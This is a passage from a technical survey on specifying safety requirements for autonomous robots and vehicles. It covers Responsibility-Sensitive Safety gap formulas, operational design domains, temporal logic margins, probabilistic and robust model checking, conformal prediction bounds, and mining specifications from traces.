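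They also dismissed the goal of never being in an accident, so RSS aims for a car that never causes one. A car surrounded by others on a highway can't stop one of them from swerving into it, and avoiding such positions would mean never leaving the parking lot. RSS formalizes the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Its five rules tell the car not to hit anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on its right of way, to take care where it can't see well, and to avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

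For a car following another in one lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

If the result is negative, the gap is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | Speeds of the rear and front cars | 20 m/s each (72 km/h) |
| ρ | Time before the rear car starts to brake | 0.5 s |
| a | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during that time | 3 m/s² |
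| b | Least braking of the rear car after that | 4 m/s² |
| B | Greatest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The front car brakes as hard as the bound allows. During the half second before it responds, the rear car travels 10 meters at its original speed plus 0.4 meters from accelerating, and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs 57.8 meters to stop, while the front car stops in 25 meters. The gap must therefore be at least 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43.2 meters. The rule of staying two seconds behind gives 40 meters.

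In this worst case, the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Once their speeds are equal, the gap therefore keeps shrinking until both have stopped, so the proof only has to compare their stopping points. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate by at most a for ρ seconds, and must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A collision can only happen after the gap becomes unsafe, and the proper response prevents one each time it does. If several cars are nearby, the software calculates the greatest acceleration that each one allows and uses the lowest, so it can handle each car separately.

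*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how to add such a rule to a car. The usual controller drives while a simple program monitors the gap. If the gap becomes unsafe, a backup controller takes over and carries out the proper response. Engineers can therefore prove the safety of the backup without proving anything about the much more complicated usual controller. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion to prove that the car-following rule prevents collisions along the lane. The paper then generates Python code from the model to test it in simulation.

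### How much depends on one number

Now suppose that the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, and nothing else in the formula changes. The rear car then needs 77.0 meters to stop instead of 57.8, so the safe gap rises from 43.2 to 62.4 meters.

If the car still keeps a gap of 43.2 meters, it will hit the stopped front car at about 10.75 m/s, or 39 km/h. The crash happens because one assumption about the environment was wrong by 1 m/s².

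In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined how such errors arise. Intel, where Weast worked, funded the research as part of a project to validate and improve RSS, so the critics had an interest in making it work. They found that the rear car's braking depends on many things that its software can't measure exactly, including the state of the tires, the temperature of the brakes and the surface under each wheel. The front car may brake on a cleared strip of road while the rear car, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

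A 10 percent downgrade also reduces braking by nearly 1 m/s², so the car that brakes at 4 m/s² would brake at only about 3 m/s². The front car loses about as much if it is on the same slope, but it may already have reached level ground. On a bend, the tires use some of their grip for turning, which leaves less for braking. The bound on the front car's braking can also fail, because some owners fit better tires and brakes, and a car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it.

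Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula misses. The formula compares the cars' final positions, but if the rear car has much better brakes, the two can collide before they stop. For example, if the speeds and response time are the same but the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4, the formula gives a safe gap of zero. In fact the rear car closes 0.9 meters before it starts to brake and another 1.5 meters before it has slowed to the front car's speed, so it needs a gap of 2.4 meters. The original proof had assumed that the rear car had the weaker brakes. Once Koopman and colleagues had noticed the other case, they could easily add a second formula to cover it.

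Uncertainty about the road is much harder to fix. An engineer could choose the worst value for every parameter, but the resulting gap would make the car useless. Koopman and colleagues calculated gaps for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) over a range of braking strengths, measured in g, the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²). With a front car that brakes at up to 1.0 g, the figures include:

| Braking of the rear car | Safe gap |
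|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 g | 695.3 m |
| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| Over 1 g | 16.7 m |

The gaps ranged from 1.4 to 727.2 meters across all the combinations. Other drivers would not tolerate a car that left a 727-meter gap in front of it on a dry summer day.

### Replies to the objection

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated part of this. A high bound on the front car's braking makes the assumptions more likely to hold but makes the rear car more timid. With no bound at all, the rear car has to treat every moving car as stationary, which in the 20 m/s example raises the gap from 43.2 to 68.2 meters. They argue that regulators should set the values, and that these can differ for wet roads, ice and snow.

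This is a good way to decide who is to blame. If a regulator has set the bound at 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10, the rear car's assumptions were all permitted. But regulation can't change a tire's grip, and a passenger in the rear car is in the same collision whoever is responsible. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, cites later research that calibrates the parameters on recordings of human driving and allows for errors in perception. Calibration can make the values more realistic, but recordings of ordinary driving will contain few examples of the hardest stops.

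Koopman and colleagues answer their own objection by dividing the domain into many small ones, which they call micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry highways and another icy hills. Each has strict bounds on braking and the other parameters, so engineers can prove a safe gap for it and check the worst case in a physical test. The car switches between micro-ODDs as conditions change. The only remaining uncertainty is whether it has selected the right one.

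They prefer micro-ODDs to putting probabilities into the formula because the guarantee within each one remains a proof. The choice of micro-ODD can still use probabilities. For example, a car approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather can switch to the bounds for ice before detecting any, since bridges freeze before the road does. A maker can also start with a few very cautious micro-ODDs and add less restrictive ones as engineers validate them.

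I think this is the best of the replies because it shows exactly where the guarantee depends on a guess, but it doesn't make the guess more accurate. A car mostly measures how well it can brake by braking, and Koopman and colleagues suggest that it might test its brakes from time to time, though they concede that this needs much more work. They also left the mathematics of switching between micro-ODDs for later.

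### Adding one traffic situation at a time

Besides accurate parameters, RSS needs rules for every kind of situation in the domain. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the original paper expresses its rules as equations of motion rather than in a logic, so nobody can formally derive their consequences. It restates the rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions. This suits RSS because the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts.

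In *製造業の現場と自動運転の未来を支えるソフトウェア技術*, a talk on software for manufacturing and automated driving, Hasuo (2024) describes another limit of the original rules, which guarantee that the car doesn't collide but not that it gets where it needs to go. His team simulated a car that had to cross two lanes among other cars and stop on the shoulder. With no safety rules, the controller cut in dangerously. With the original rules, it avoided a collision but never reached the shoulder. The team then derived rules that cover a whole sequence of maneuvers. With these rules, the car braked, merged behind another car and stopped on the shoulder.

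Each new driving situation takes about one person-month of proof work, according to Hasuo, and countries with different traffic laws need different rules. He expects proofs to cover steadily more situations, because a finished proof stays valid. The mathematics does stay valid, but a new traffic law or road layout can make a proof out of date. The total work also can't be estimated from his figure, because nobody knows how many situations a city contains.

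### Domains as code, from data and with probabilities

Many domains are still written in ordinary language. Skoglund and colleagues wrote one in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuring software. An engineer starts from a template based on ISO 34503 and fills in the values for a particular vehicle. In their example, lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2 meters, and the program rejects any other value. The template has no default for which side of the road traffic drives on, so the engineer has to choose one. Skoglund and colleagues use only restrictive definitions. The finished domain can be exported for use in testing tools.

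The researchers illustrated the method with an automotive example but did not try it on a vehicle. The method is a tool for verification rather than validation, because it can detect a contradictory or incomplete entry but cannot check whether the streets of the district have lanes of the declared width.

Experts may also be unable to write the domain at all. They can usually give a range for each condition, but it is much harder to say which combinations occur together, especially when they depend on the weather. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore build the domain from recorded conditions. Each recording that counts as inside becomes the center of a bell-shaped curve, whose value is 1 at that point and falls toward 0 farther away. For a new condition x, the program combines the values α₁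 to α_N of all the curves:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The condition is inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. Suppose two recordings give it values of 0.5 and 0.6 and the rest give it 0. The combined value is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.7 the condition is inside, even though neither recording would be enough alone. The program sets the threshold using recordings it held back, to limit how often it wrongly excludes a valid condition. If the data include conditions known to be outside, the program narrows the nearby curves until the values for all those conditions fall below the threshold.

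This avoids a fault of simpler methods that draw one convex shape around all the data. If the recordings came from freezing days and hot days, that shape would also include every mild day, even if nobody had tried the system on one. Christensen and colleagues tested their method on synthetic benchmarks and a real aviation case. However, somebody still has to decide which recordings count as inside the domain. If the system got through a dangerous condition by luck, labeling that recording as inside would add the dangerous condition to the domain.

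Neither a list nor a shape gives the frequency of each condition, which matters for systems that learn from data because they always make some errors. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a program that recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Its accuracy over the declared domain of cats and dogs depends on the proportion of each. It is 94 percent in a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86 percent with those numbers reversed. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about 3 to 4, it would be 90.7 percent.

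Wiesbrock's solution is to attach probabilities to the domain. Writing out the probability of every condition given every other would be unmanageable, so engineers specify how common each condition is by itself and describe the main dependencies, such as lower temperatures in winter. Algorithms then complete the model. Engineers can use it to generate tests in which conditions occur about as often as in reality, and to calculate how many tests they need to support a claimed accuracy. He demonstrated the modeling on automatic train operation, including tracks, signals, weather and road crossings.

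The demonstration shows that an engineer can build such a model for a complicated domain, but it doesn't show that the model's probabilities are right. Testing conditions in realistic proportions also leaves rare dangers almost untested. If there is ice on the track in one hour out of every thousand, a representative set of 1,000 tests will contain about one with ice. A train maker that wants to know how its system behaves on ice has to test that condition separately.

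## The case for requirements that can be met by degrees or with a stated probability

Wiesbrock attached probabilities to the conditions of use, but engineers can also put them into the requirement itself. Supporters of this approach argue that a yes-or-no requirement is often impossible to meet in an uncertain environment. For example, no controller can guarantee that the corridor robot will always deliver medicine within ten minutes, because somebody may leave a bed in the way. Engineers could assume that someone will move the bed, or exclude corridors with beds from the domain. Or they could weaken the requirement by stating how well or how often the robot must meet it, or which requirement the robot may give up first.

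### Measuring the margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes how well a system meets a requirement. It works with measured quantities such as distance, and its operators have time limits. The formula □[0,5] p means that p holds throughout the next five seconds, and ◇[0,600] delivered means that a delivery occurs within ten minutes. Without the time limit, the second formula would allow any delay.

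STL also gives each recording a number, its robustness or margin, which is positive if the recording satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the rules for calculating it. In simplified form, with d for the distance to the nearest person in meters, they are:

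| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| d ≥ 1 | d − 1 |
| not p | The margin of p with its sign reversed |
| p and q | The smaller of the two margins |
| □[0,5] p | The smallest margin of p during the five seconds |
| ◇[0,5] p | The largest margin of p during the five seconds |

Suppose the robot must stay at least 1 meter from people for five seconds, □[0,5](d ≥ 1), and its scanner measures the distance once a second:

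| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Margin (m) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The smallest margin is 0.2 meters, so the recording satisfies the formula with 0.2 meters to spare.

Suppose that each reading may be wrong by up to 0.3 meters. At three seconds, the person may have been only 0.9 meters away, a margin of −0.1. The robot may still have kept its distance, but the recording no longer proves it. To allow for the error, the measured distance must be at least 1.3 meters. A yes-or-no check would have passed the recording without showing how small an error could change the result.

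The margin depends only on the worst moment, however, so a robot that comes within 1.2 meters of a person once gets the same score as one that follows a person at 1.2 meters for the whole five seconds. It can also mix units. If the robot must both stay 1 meter away and move at no more than 0.3 meters per second, the speed margin can never exceed 0.3, while the distance margin may be several meters. The speed margin will then usually be smaller and determine the combined score, even if speed matters less. Engineers have to rescale the quantities before comparing them, which requires judging how much each one matters.

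### Requirements with a probability

A margin describes a single run. To state how often a requirement must hold, engineers need a model with probabilities, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions available in each state. For each state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A strategy chooses the action in each state. Once the strategy is fixed, no choices remain, and the model becomes a Markov chain.

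Suppose the corridor robot reaches a closed automatic door and has three steps left before its delivery is late. It can wait, in which case the door opens at each step with probability 0.8 and the robot goes through at once. Or it can take a detour through a crowded waiting room. The detour uses all three steps and has a 0.98 chance of getting the robot to the other side on time without touching anyone. The engineer could write the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a temporal logic with probabilities:

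P≥0.99 [ ¬contact U≤3 arrived ]

Read aloud, it is: "With probability at least 0.99, the robot arrives within three steps and touches nobody before it arrives."

A probabilistic model checker works backward from the deadline. With one step left, waiting succeeds with probability 0.8. With two steps left, either the door opens at once or the robot gets one more try, so the probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.96. With three steps left, it is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.96, or 0.992. Waiting therefore satisfies the requirement, but the detour, at 0.98, doesn't.

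*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys 25 years of such calculations. Technical standards for safety-critical systems often state acceptable probabilities or rates of failure, so requirements with a stated probability fit existing practice. In one early application, researchers checked two airbag designs against safety standards and identified the causes of the violations. Others combined pacemaker designs with a probabilistic model of the heart to calculate how likely the device was to work correctly. Models with a regular structure can be very large, and a study of the Bluetooth protocol used models with more than 10 billion states.

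A single probability can hide important differences between failures, though. In the formula for the door, arriving late and bumping into a patient both count as failure. An engineer could write two formulas, requiring a much higher probability of avoiding contact than of arriving on time. But somebody must then decide which requirements are strict and which are flexible.

### Marking what is negotiable

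RELAX, a requirements language for systems that adapt while they run, records which requirements may be loosened. By convention, each requirement contains the word SHALL, which means that the system must always do what follows. In *RELAX*, Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues (2010) ask whether each requirement must always hold. If so, it is an invariant, and the system may never trade it away. If not, and the environment is too uncertain for the system always to meet it, the requirement's writer loosens it with operators such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE, AS MANY AS POSSIBLE or AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO a stated quantity.

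They tried this on an existing plan for a smart home, in which an elderly woman called Mary needs to eat and drink properly. The plan came from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE. Some of the requirements were:

| Original requirement | After the RELAX process |
|---|---|
| The fridge communicates with food packages | With AS MANY packages AS POSSIBLE |
| The system ensures a minimum intake of liquid | AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO the ideal during the day; the minimum BEFORE bedtime |
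| The system minimizes energy use | AS FEW units AS POSSIBLE in normal operation |
| The system raises an alarm if Mary is inactive for too long | Unchanged |
| The system minimizes delay once there is an alarm | Unchanged |

In an emergency, the house can therefore divert resources from the fridge to the alarm. Engineers could instead list the alternatives in advance ("if a device is malfunctioning, use a neighboring device"), but the system would then have no permitted response to a situation they had not listed.

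Whoever writes the requirement also records the relevant facts about the environment (ENV), what the sensors can measure (MON), how the two are related (REL) and which other requirements are affected (DEP). For the liquid requirement, the relevant fact is how much Mary drinks, but a sensor in her cup measures only how much leaves the cup. She sometimes waters the flowers from the cup, so the plan also needs moisture sensors in the flowerpots. The indicator at Three Mile Island had the same problem, since it tracked the current and not the valve, but here the writer finds the problem while writing the requirement.

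RELAX gets its formal meaning from fuzzy logic, in which something can belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1. For example, the fuzzy number "roughly 2" has a triangular graph. The number 2 belongs to it fully, numbers below 1.5 or above 2.5 don't belong at all, and 1.75 belongs to degree 0.5. For AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE, the degree is 1 if the event happens immediately and falls as the delay grows. Whittle and colleagues chose fuzzy logic over probability because an engineer can use probability to estimate how likely the robot is to deliver within ten minutes, but not to judge whether ten minutes is early enough.

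*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) criticizes RELAX as vague, because an engineer can claim only a degree of satisfaction. It also objects that RELAX lets designers choose how to meet a relaxed requirement, and the people who asked for the system may not like the choice. The definition of AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE supports the first objection. The degree of satisfaction falls toward zero as the delay grows but never reaches it, so a delivery after a century still satisfies the requirement very slightly. The liquid requirement avoids this by adding a firm minimum before bedtime, and engineers could do the same for any relaxed requirement that matters. The second objection is harder to answer because RELAX deliberately leaves numerical thresholds to a later stage, so the people who agree to "as early as possible" may not have agreed on how late is too late. No industrial partner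 had applied RELAX independently when Whittle and colleagues published it.

### Sixty specifications for a domestic robot

Engineers can also calculate how much they would gain by relaxing a requirement. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2016) does this for a robot that helps a person with memory loss. The two share a floor divided into 7 by 7 cells, and the model treats the person's erratic movement as random. At each step, the robot can stay still or move north, south, east or west. Moving drains its battery, which it can recharge at a station in one corner. It has to reach and serve the person without a collision.

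Ideally the robot would move slowly, for safety, and serve the person quickly. Morse and colleagues considered six speed limits (v ≤ 1 to v ≤ 6) and ten limits on the service time (t ≤ 1 to t ≤ 10), which gives 60 specifications. They ordered these by strictness, where one specification is weaker than another if it permits everything the other permits and more. The strictest is v ≤ 1 with t ≤ 1, and the weakest is v ≤ 6 with t ≤ 10. Some pairs can't be ordered; for example, v ≤ 2 with t ≤ 6 is stricter about speed than v ≤ 4 with t ≤ 4 but more lenient about time.

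They then built a Markov decision process in PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. They assigned probabilities to the person's moves but left the robot's moves open, so the model covered every possible controller. For each specification, PRISM calculated the highest probability of success that any controller could achieve from each starting state, then reported the lowest of these probabilities. If that figure is too low, better programming won't help, and the engineer has to change the specification or the robot. Each run took between ten seconds and a minute on an ordinary computer.

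Weakening a specification can never lower the probability of meeting it, because every run that meets the stricter version also meets the weaker one. The acceptable specifications therefore lie on one side of a boundary, and engineers can look for the strictest ones on that side. In a larger problem, they could approximate the boundary by checking only a sample of the specifications.

The team repeated the analysis for nine initial battery charges, from 25 units down to 1:

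| Speed limit | Time limit | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| v ≤ 1 | t ≤ 1 | Infeasible at every battery charge |
| v ≤ 4 | t ≤ 4 | Acceptable if the charge starts above 5 units |
| v ≤ 3 | t ≤ 5 | Acceptable if the charge starts above 5 units |
| v ≤ 2 | t ≤ 6 | Acceptable if the charge starts above 5 units; preferred |

Morse and colleagues preferred the last compromise because the slowest robot is the safest. They also identified a lower threshold, a charge above 4 units, at which they called only the two faster compromises acceptable.

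The calculation shows what each compromise gives up, but people still have to choose between them. The preference for the slow robot rests on a judgment that two extra time cycles matter less than the difference in speed, and a person who needs help urgently might disagree. Reporting the result from the worst starting position is also cautious, because one awkward position can make a specification look poor even when the robot would do well from all the others. Morse and colleagues therefore suggest looking at the average too. The study covers a model, and a real robot's controller might perform worse than the best possible one.

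### One wrong probability

The main objection is that the calculated probability is only as accurate as the model of the environment, as Morse and colleagues acknowledge. Choosing the model's probabilities requires evidence or knowledge of the domain, and any inaccuracy in them carries over to the result. They modelled the movements of a person with memory loss as random, but a real person may keep returning to the same chair.

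In the door example, if the door opens with probability 0.5 at each step instead of 0.8, waiting succeeds with probability 0.875 instead of 0.992. The robot is then late about 16 times as often as the engineer calculated, although the calculation contains no mistake. Measuring the probability of rare and serious failures can also take an impractical amount of driving.

One partial remedy is to make the probability depend on conditions that the system can observe. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of events linked by probabilities, to connect fog, light, speed and other conditions to how well the car's program detects obstacles. While the car is moving, the network updates the estimate of the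 car's safety and of how uncertain that estimate is. This is better than using one number for all weather, but the probabilities in the network may also be wrong.

### Using a set of models

Another reply is to drop the assumption that the probabilities are known exactly. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys models in which each probability may take any value in a given set, often an interval. The analysis becomes a game in which the robot chooses actions and an opponent, called nature, chooses the worst probabilities that the set allows. A robust strategy is the one that does best against this opponent.

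Suppose the engineer knows only that the door opens with probability between 0.6 and 0.9 at each step and that the detour succeeds with probability between 0.96 and 0.99.

| Robot's choice | Chance of success with the original estimates | Chance of success in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the door | 0.992 | 0.936 |
| Take the detour | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The detour has the better worst case, but neither option now meets the 0.99 requirement. The engineer learns that the original guarantee depended on the estimate for the door. The robust strategy also sends the robot through a crowd to avoid being late, which is a bad trade if the detour's failures include bumping into patients. Using a set of models accounts for uncertain probabilities, but it doesn't correct a formula that gives lateness and collisions equal weight.

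The opponent resembles the environment player in reactive synthesis but has limited powers. If the interval for the door ran from 0 to 1, the opponent could keep the door closed forever, just as the environment player could move walls when no assumption prevented it. The width of the interval is therefore an assumption too. A wider interval is more likely to contain the true value but gives a weaker guarantee.

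Suilen and colleagues explain that the result also depends on whether nature's choices in different states are linked. The simplest sets treat them as independent. On a route through both the door and the waiting room, nature can then combine a quiet Sunday's slow door with a busy Monday's crowd, which makes the guarantee too pessimistic. Linking the choices would be more realistic, but it changes the difficulty of the calculation.

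Engineers can already use these models in the model checkers PRISM and Storm. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) provides a method that handles many kinds of uncertainty set and gives the precision of its current answer at any time. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) extends the approach to games in which several agents choose their actions at the same time, as a robot and a pedestrian do when they meet. These advances make the worst case easier to compute, but they can't show that the true probabilities lie inside the uncertainty set.

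### Bounds from recorded errors

Conformal prediction uses recorded errors to bound the next error, whatever the shape of their distribution, without modeling the environment's probabilities. Suppose a program forecasts the corridor robot's margin for the next five seconds. An engineer collects 99 recorded runs that the program was not trained on, subtracts the true margin from the forecast in each run, and sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest.

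To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, the engineer sorts the errors from K runs from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With δ = 0.2 and 99 runs, this is the 80th smallest error. If that error is 0.15 meters and the program now forecasts a margin of 0.2 meters, the true margin will be at least 0.05 meters with probability at least 0.8, so the robot will keep its distance with at least that probability. The bound holds even if the program forecasts badly, but the errors are then large and the bound is too wide to be useful.

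This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new run could have come anywhere in the sequence of recorded runs without changing the probabilities. The assumption holds if all the runs come independently from the same distribution, but it fails if the engineer recorded at night and the robot works at noon. The probability is also an average over runs, so a robot may keep its distance in 80 percent of runs overall but much less often during visiting hours.

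Zhao and colleagues allow for a limited change in conditions. They measure the change by the total variation distance, ε, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to any one event. The position of the error in the list then rises to (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε). With ε = 0.1, the engineer must use the 90th smallest error instead of the 80th. If that error is 0.25 meters, a forecast margin of 0.2 meters is no longer enough for the guarantee. Once ε reaches δ, the bound becomes infinite, so the method gives no useful guarantee.

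Zhao and colleagues first tested this on what they call a simple academic example, the simulated altitude of an F-16. The test runs had more random noise than the 2,000 recorded ones, and they wanted the bound to hold in 80 percent of runs. When they bounded the margin of the whole formula directly, only the version that allowed for the extra noise reached that level. Variants that put a separate bound on each condition or measurement reached it even without the correction, because they were more cautious.

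The second test simulated a swarm of five drones flying among 14 obstacles. One drone had to reach its goal in time while staying clear of the ground and the obstacles. The reference speed was 6 in the recorded runs and 5.9 in the test runs. The corrected bound again held in at least about the intended share of runs. But reducing the speed by less than 2 percent changed the distribution by an estimated 0.172, which was 86 percent of the change the method could tolerate at the allowed failure probability of 0.2. A real move from a simulator to a hospital could easily exceed that limit.

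Zhao and colleagues also estimated the size of the change from test runs, which represented the system after deployment. This was reasonable for checking the method, but an engineer who wants a guarantee before deployment has no such runs and must assume a limit on the change. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes using a similar bound during operation, where the system overrides its usual controller if the worst-case margin becomes negative. This can prevent some violations, but the override depends on the same assumed limit.

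Another option is to collect a small amount of data after deployment. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, use such data to estimate how much more or less common each kind of run is in deployment than in the original recordings, then weight the recorded runs by that ratio. If crowded corridors are three times as common at noon as they were in the recordings, the runs with crowds count three times as much. This method can correct for changes in how often known situations occur, but not for situations missing from the recordings, because there are no runs to reweight.

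## The case for deriving specifications from data and demonstrations

The approaches so far all begin with a written requirement, even if only a loose one. Supporters of a bottom-up approach argue that for many systems nobody can write one. They instead use a program to find a specification that fits examples, such as logs of good and bad runs or demonstrations by a skilled person.

### Why there may be nothing to write down

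The case for deriving specifications from data is clearest for systems that learn to see. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo et al., 2025) discusses a rule, based on Virginia's driving code, that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is in front of it, in the same lane and within 10 meters. The ban on accelerating is easy to formalize for a neural network that drives from camera images, because the network outputs a number for acceleration, which must not be above zero. The condition about the other vehicle has to be written in terms of the image, which has 900 by 256 pixels with three color values each, or 691,200 numbers. Nobody knows how to write "in the same lane" as a formula over those numbers, because lanes curve, paint wears off, light changes, and vehicles come in many shapes and colors. Pedestrians are hard to define in pixels for similar reasons.

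*Specification Engineering*, a report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues on a September 2025 seminar, includes a partial reply from Ekaterina Komendantskaya. She points out that engineers often know the critical distance or drug dose beyond which the system becomes unsafe, and can derive a specification for the network from it. This works well if the network receives a measured distance and outputs a braking command, but it doesn't help define which images contain an obstacle.

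In fields such as radiology, where experts have never fully written down their skill, recordings of their decisions may be the best available description of the task.

Engineers designing a robot swarm may not know which rules for each robot will produce the behavior they want from the group. Suppose six drones must form a single radio network, and each has a range of 50 meters. Requiring every drone to stay within 50 meters of at least two others doesn't guarantee a single network, because the drones could split into two groups of three, 500 meters apart, and still obey the rule. Requiring more neighbors doesn't fix this for larger swarms, which could still split into larger groups.

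The engineers can state that messages must be able to travel between any two drones through the others, but they can't tell from this group property what each drone should do. Abeywickrama and colleagues therefore call for specifications at the level of the swarm. Examples could help, because an observer can tell whether the drones in a recorded flight stayed connected without knowing which rules kept them connected. However, a swarm's behavior also depends on its size, so rules learned from six drones may fail with sixty.

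### Systems without a coherent specification

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from a company that does formal verification for clients, makes a broader claim. It argues that outside a few domains, there is reason to believe that nobody can write a precise and coherent specification. It lists five characteristics that the most useful formal specifications often have. The last column applies them to the corridor robot:

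| Characteristic | Meaning | Corridor robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematically clean | Fairly simple mathematics can express it | True of braking, not of politeness |
| Easy to reason about | People or programs can use it to understand the system | True of an empty corridor, less so of a crowded one |
| Encapsulated | It describes what happens at a clear boundary between the system and the outside | The scanner and motors form a boundary, but injuries happen beyond it |
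| Broadly agreed upon | Designers and users agree that the system should match it | Nurses and patients may disagree |
| Stable under change | It changes little when the system evolves | A new ward may need new rules |

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) fit these criteria well, and they are the main successes of formal verification. Other clients have given Galois specifications ranging from two slides to a 7,000-page document. When Galois finds that a system doesn't match its specification, the client may reply that the difference doesn't matter, or that the rule changed six months ago.

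The essay's main example is PDF, a document format with a well-maintained standard that many files break. Users tend to blame the reader program when a file won't open, so every reader program tries to repair faulty files, each slightly differently. In a large collection, most files are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Galois spent several years formalizing the format for SafeDocs, a project of the US defense research agency DARPA. The resulting specification neither matched what real PDF readers do nor established what they should do.

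This is good evidence that a complete specification may not exist, even for a format with a published standard. It is weaker evidence about robots, because a specification doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Galois concedes that most systems obey some formal specification in their core functions, and the corridor robot can have a precise rule about braking even if nobody can define good manners. The PDF case also counts against learning from examples, because two readers that repair the same file differently would supply contradictory examples. Galois recommends partial specifications that are immediately useful, as test cases are.

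### Mining formulas from recorded runs

Specification mining is the search for a formula that fits recorded runs, or traces. Early tools looked for regularities in software logs. For example, according to *AutoFlows++* (2026), Perracotta found rules about the order of events. Newer tools usually look for a formula that is true of every good run and false of every bad one.

Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, do this for GR(1), the restricted form of LTL that makes synthesis faster:

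1. The engineer supplies good and bad runs and says which signals belong to the environment and which to the system.
2. The program takes the GR(1) structure as a frame with blanks for the assumptions and guarantees. It begins with a few blanks and one signal in each.
3. It uses a solver to look for a way to fill the blanks. Every good run must satisfy the formula, and every bad run must meet all the assumptions but break at least one guarantee.
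4. If there is no such way, the program tries more blanks or more signals per blank. It returns the first formula that fits.

Separating the two kinds of signal prevents a miner from returning unrealizable formulas, which no controller can guarantee. On one problem, ATLAS, a miner for full LTL, returned a formula requiring only that a certain sender eventually make a request. The sender belongs to the environment, so a controller can't ensure that it does. Out of 120 test problems, ATLAS found formulas for 51 within three minutes, and 12 of those were unrealizable. The new program found formulas for 98, all of them realizable. Each formula fits the runs and has a controller that satisfies it, but it may still differ from the specification that produced the runs.

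A small example shows how easily this happens. Suppose an engineer wants to recover the corridor robot's rule □(near → ○slow) from these runs, each of which starts at step 1:

| Run | Label | Person near | Robot slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | At step 2 only | At step 3 only |
| B | Bad | At step 2 only | Never |
| C | Good | Never | Never |
| D | Bad | At step 2 only | At step 4 only |

With only runs A and B, the intended rule fits, but so does ◇slow, which requires the robot to be slow at some point. A miner that ranks shorter formulas higher will return ◇slow. A robot could slow down once to dock with its charger, then pass every patient at full speed, and still satisfy this formula.

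Run C rules out ◇slow, because it is a good run in which the robot is never slow. But □(near → ◇slow) still fits, and it allows the robot to slow down long after it has passed the person. Run D rules out that formula too. But ○near → ○○slow fits all four runs, although it requires only that the robot be slow at step 3 if a person is near at step 2. Each new run can eliminate some wrong formulas, but the engineer can't tell from the runs alone whether any remain.

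A miner also can't learn a distinction that its specification language can't express. For example, an ordinary LTL miner can't separate a good delivery from a bad one if they differ only in how long they took. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) turns the important delays into new true-or-false signals, then runs an LTL miner on them. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) extends mining to signals that carry numbers or other data.

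### Learning from demonstrations that may be wrong

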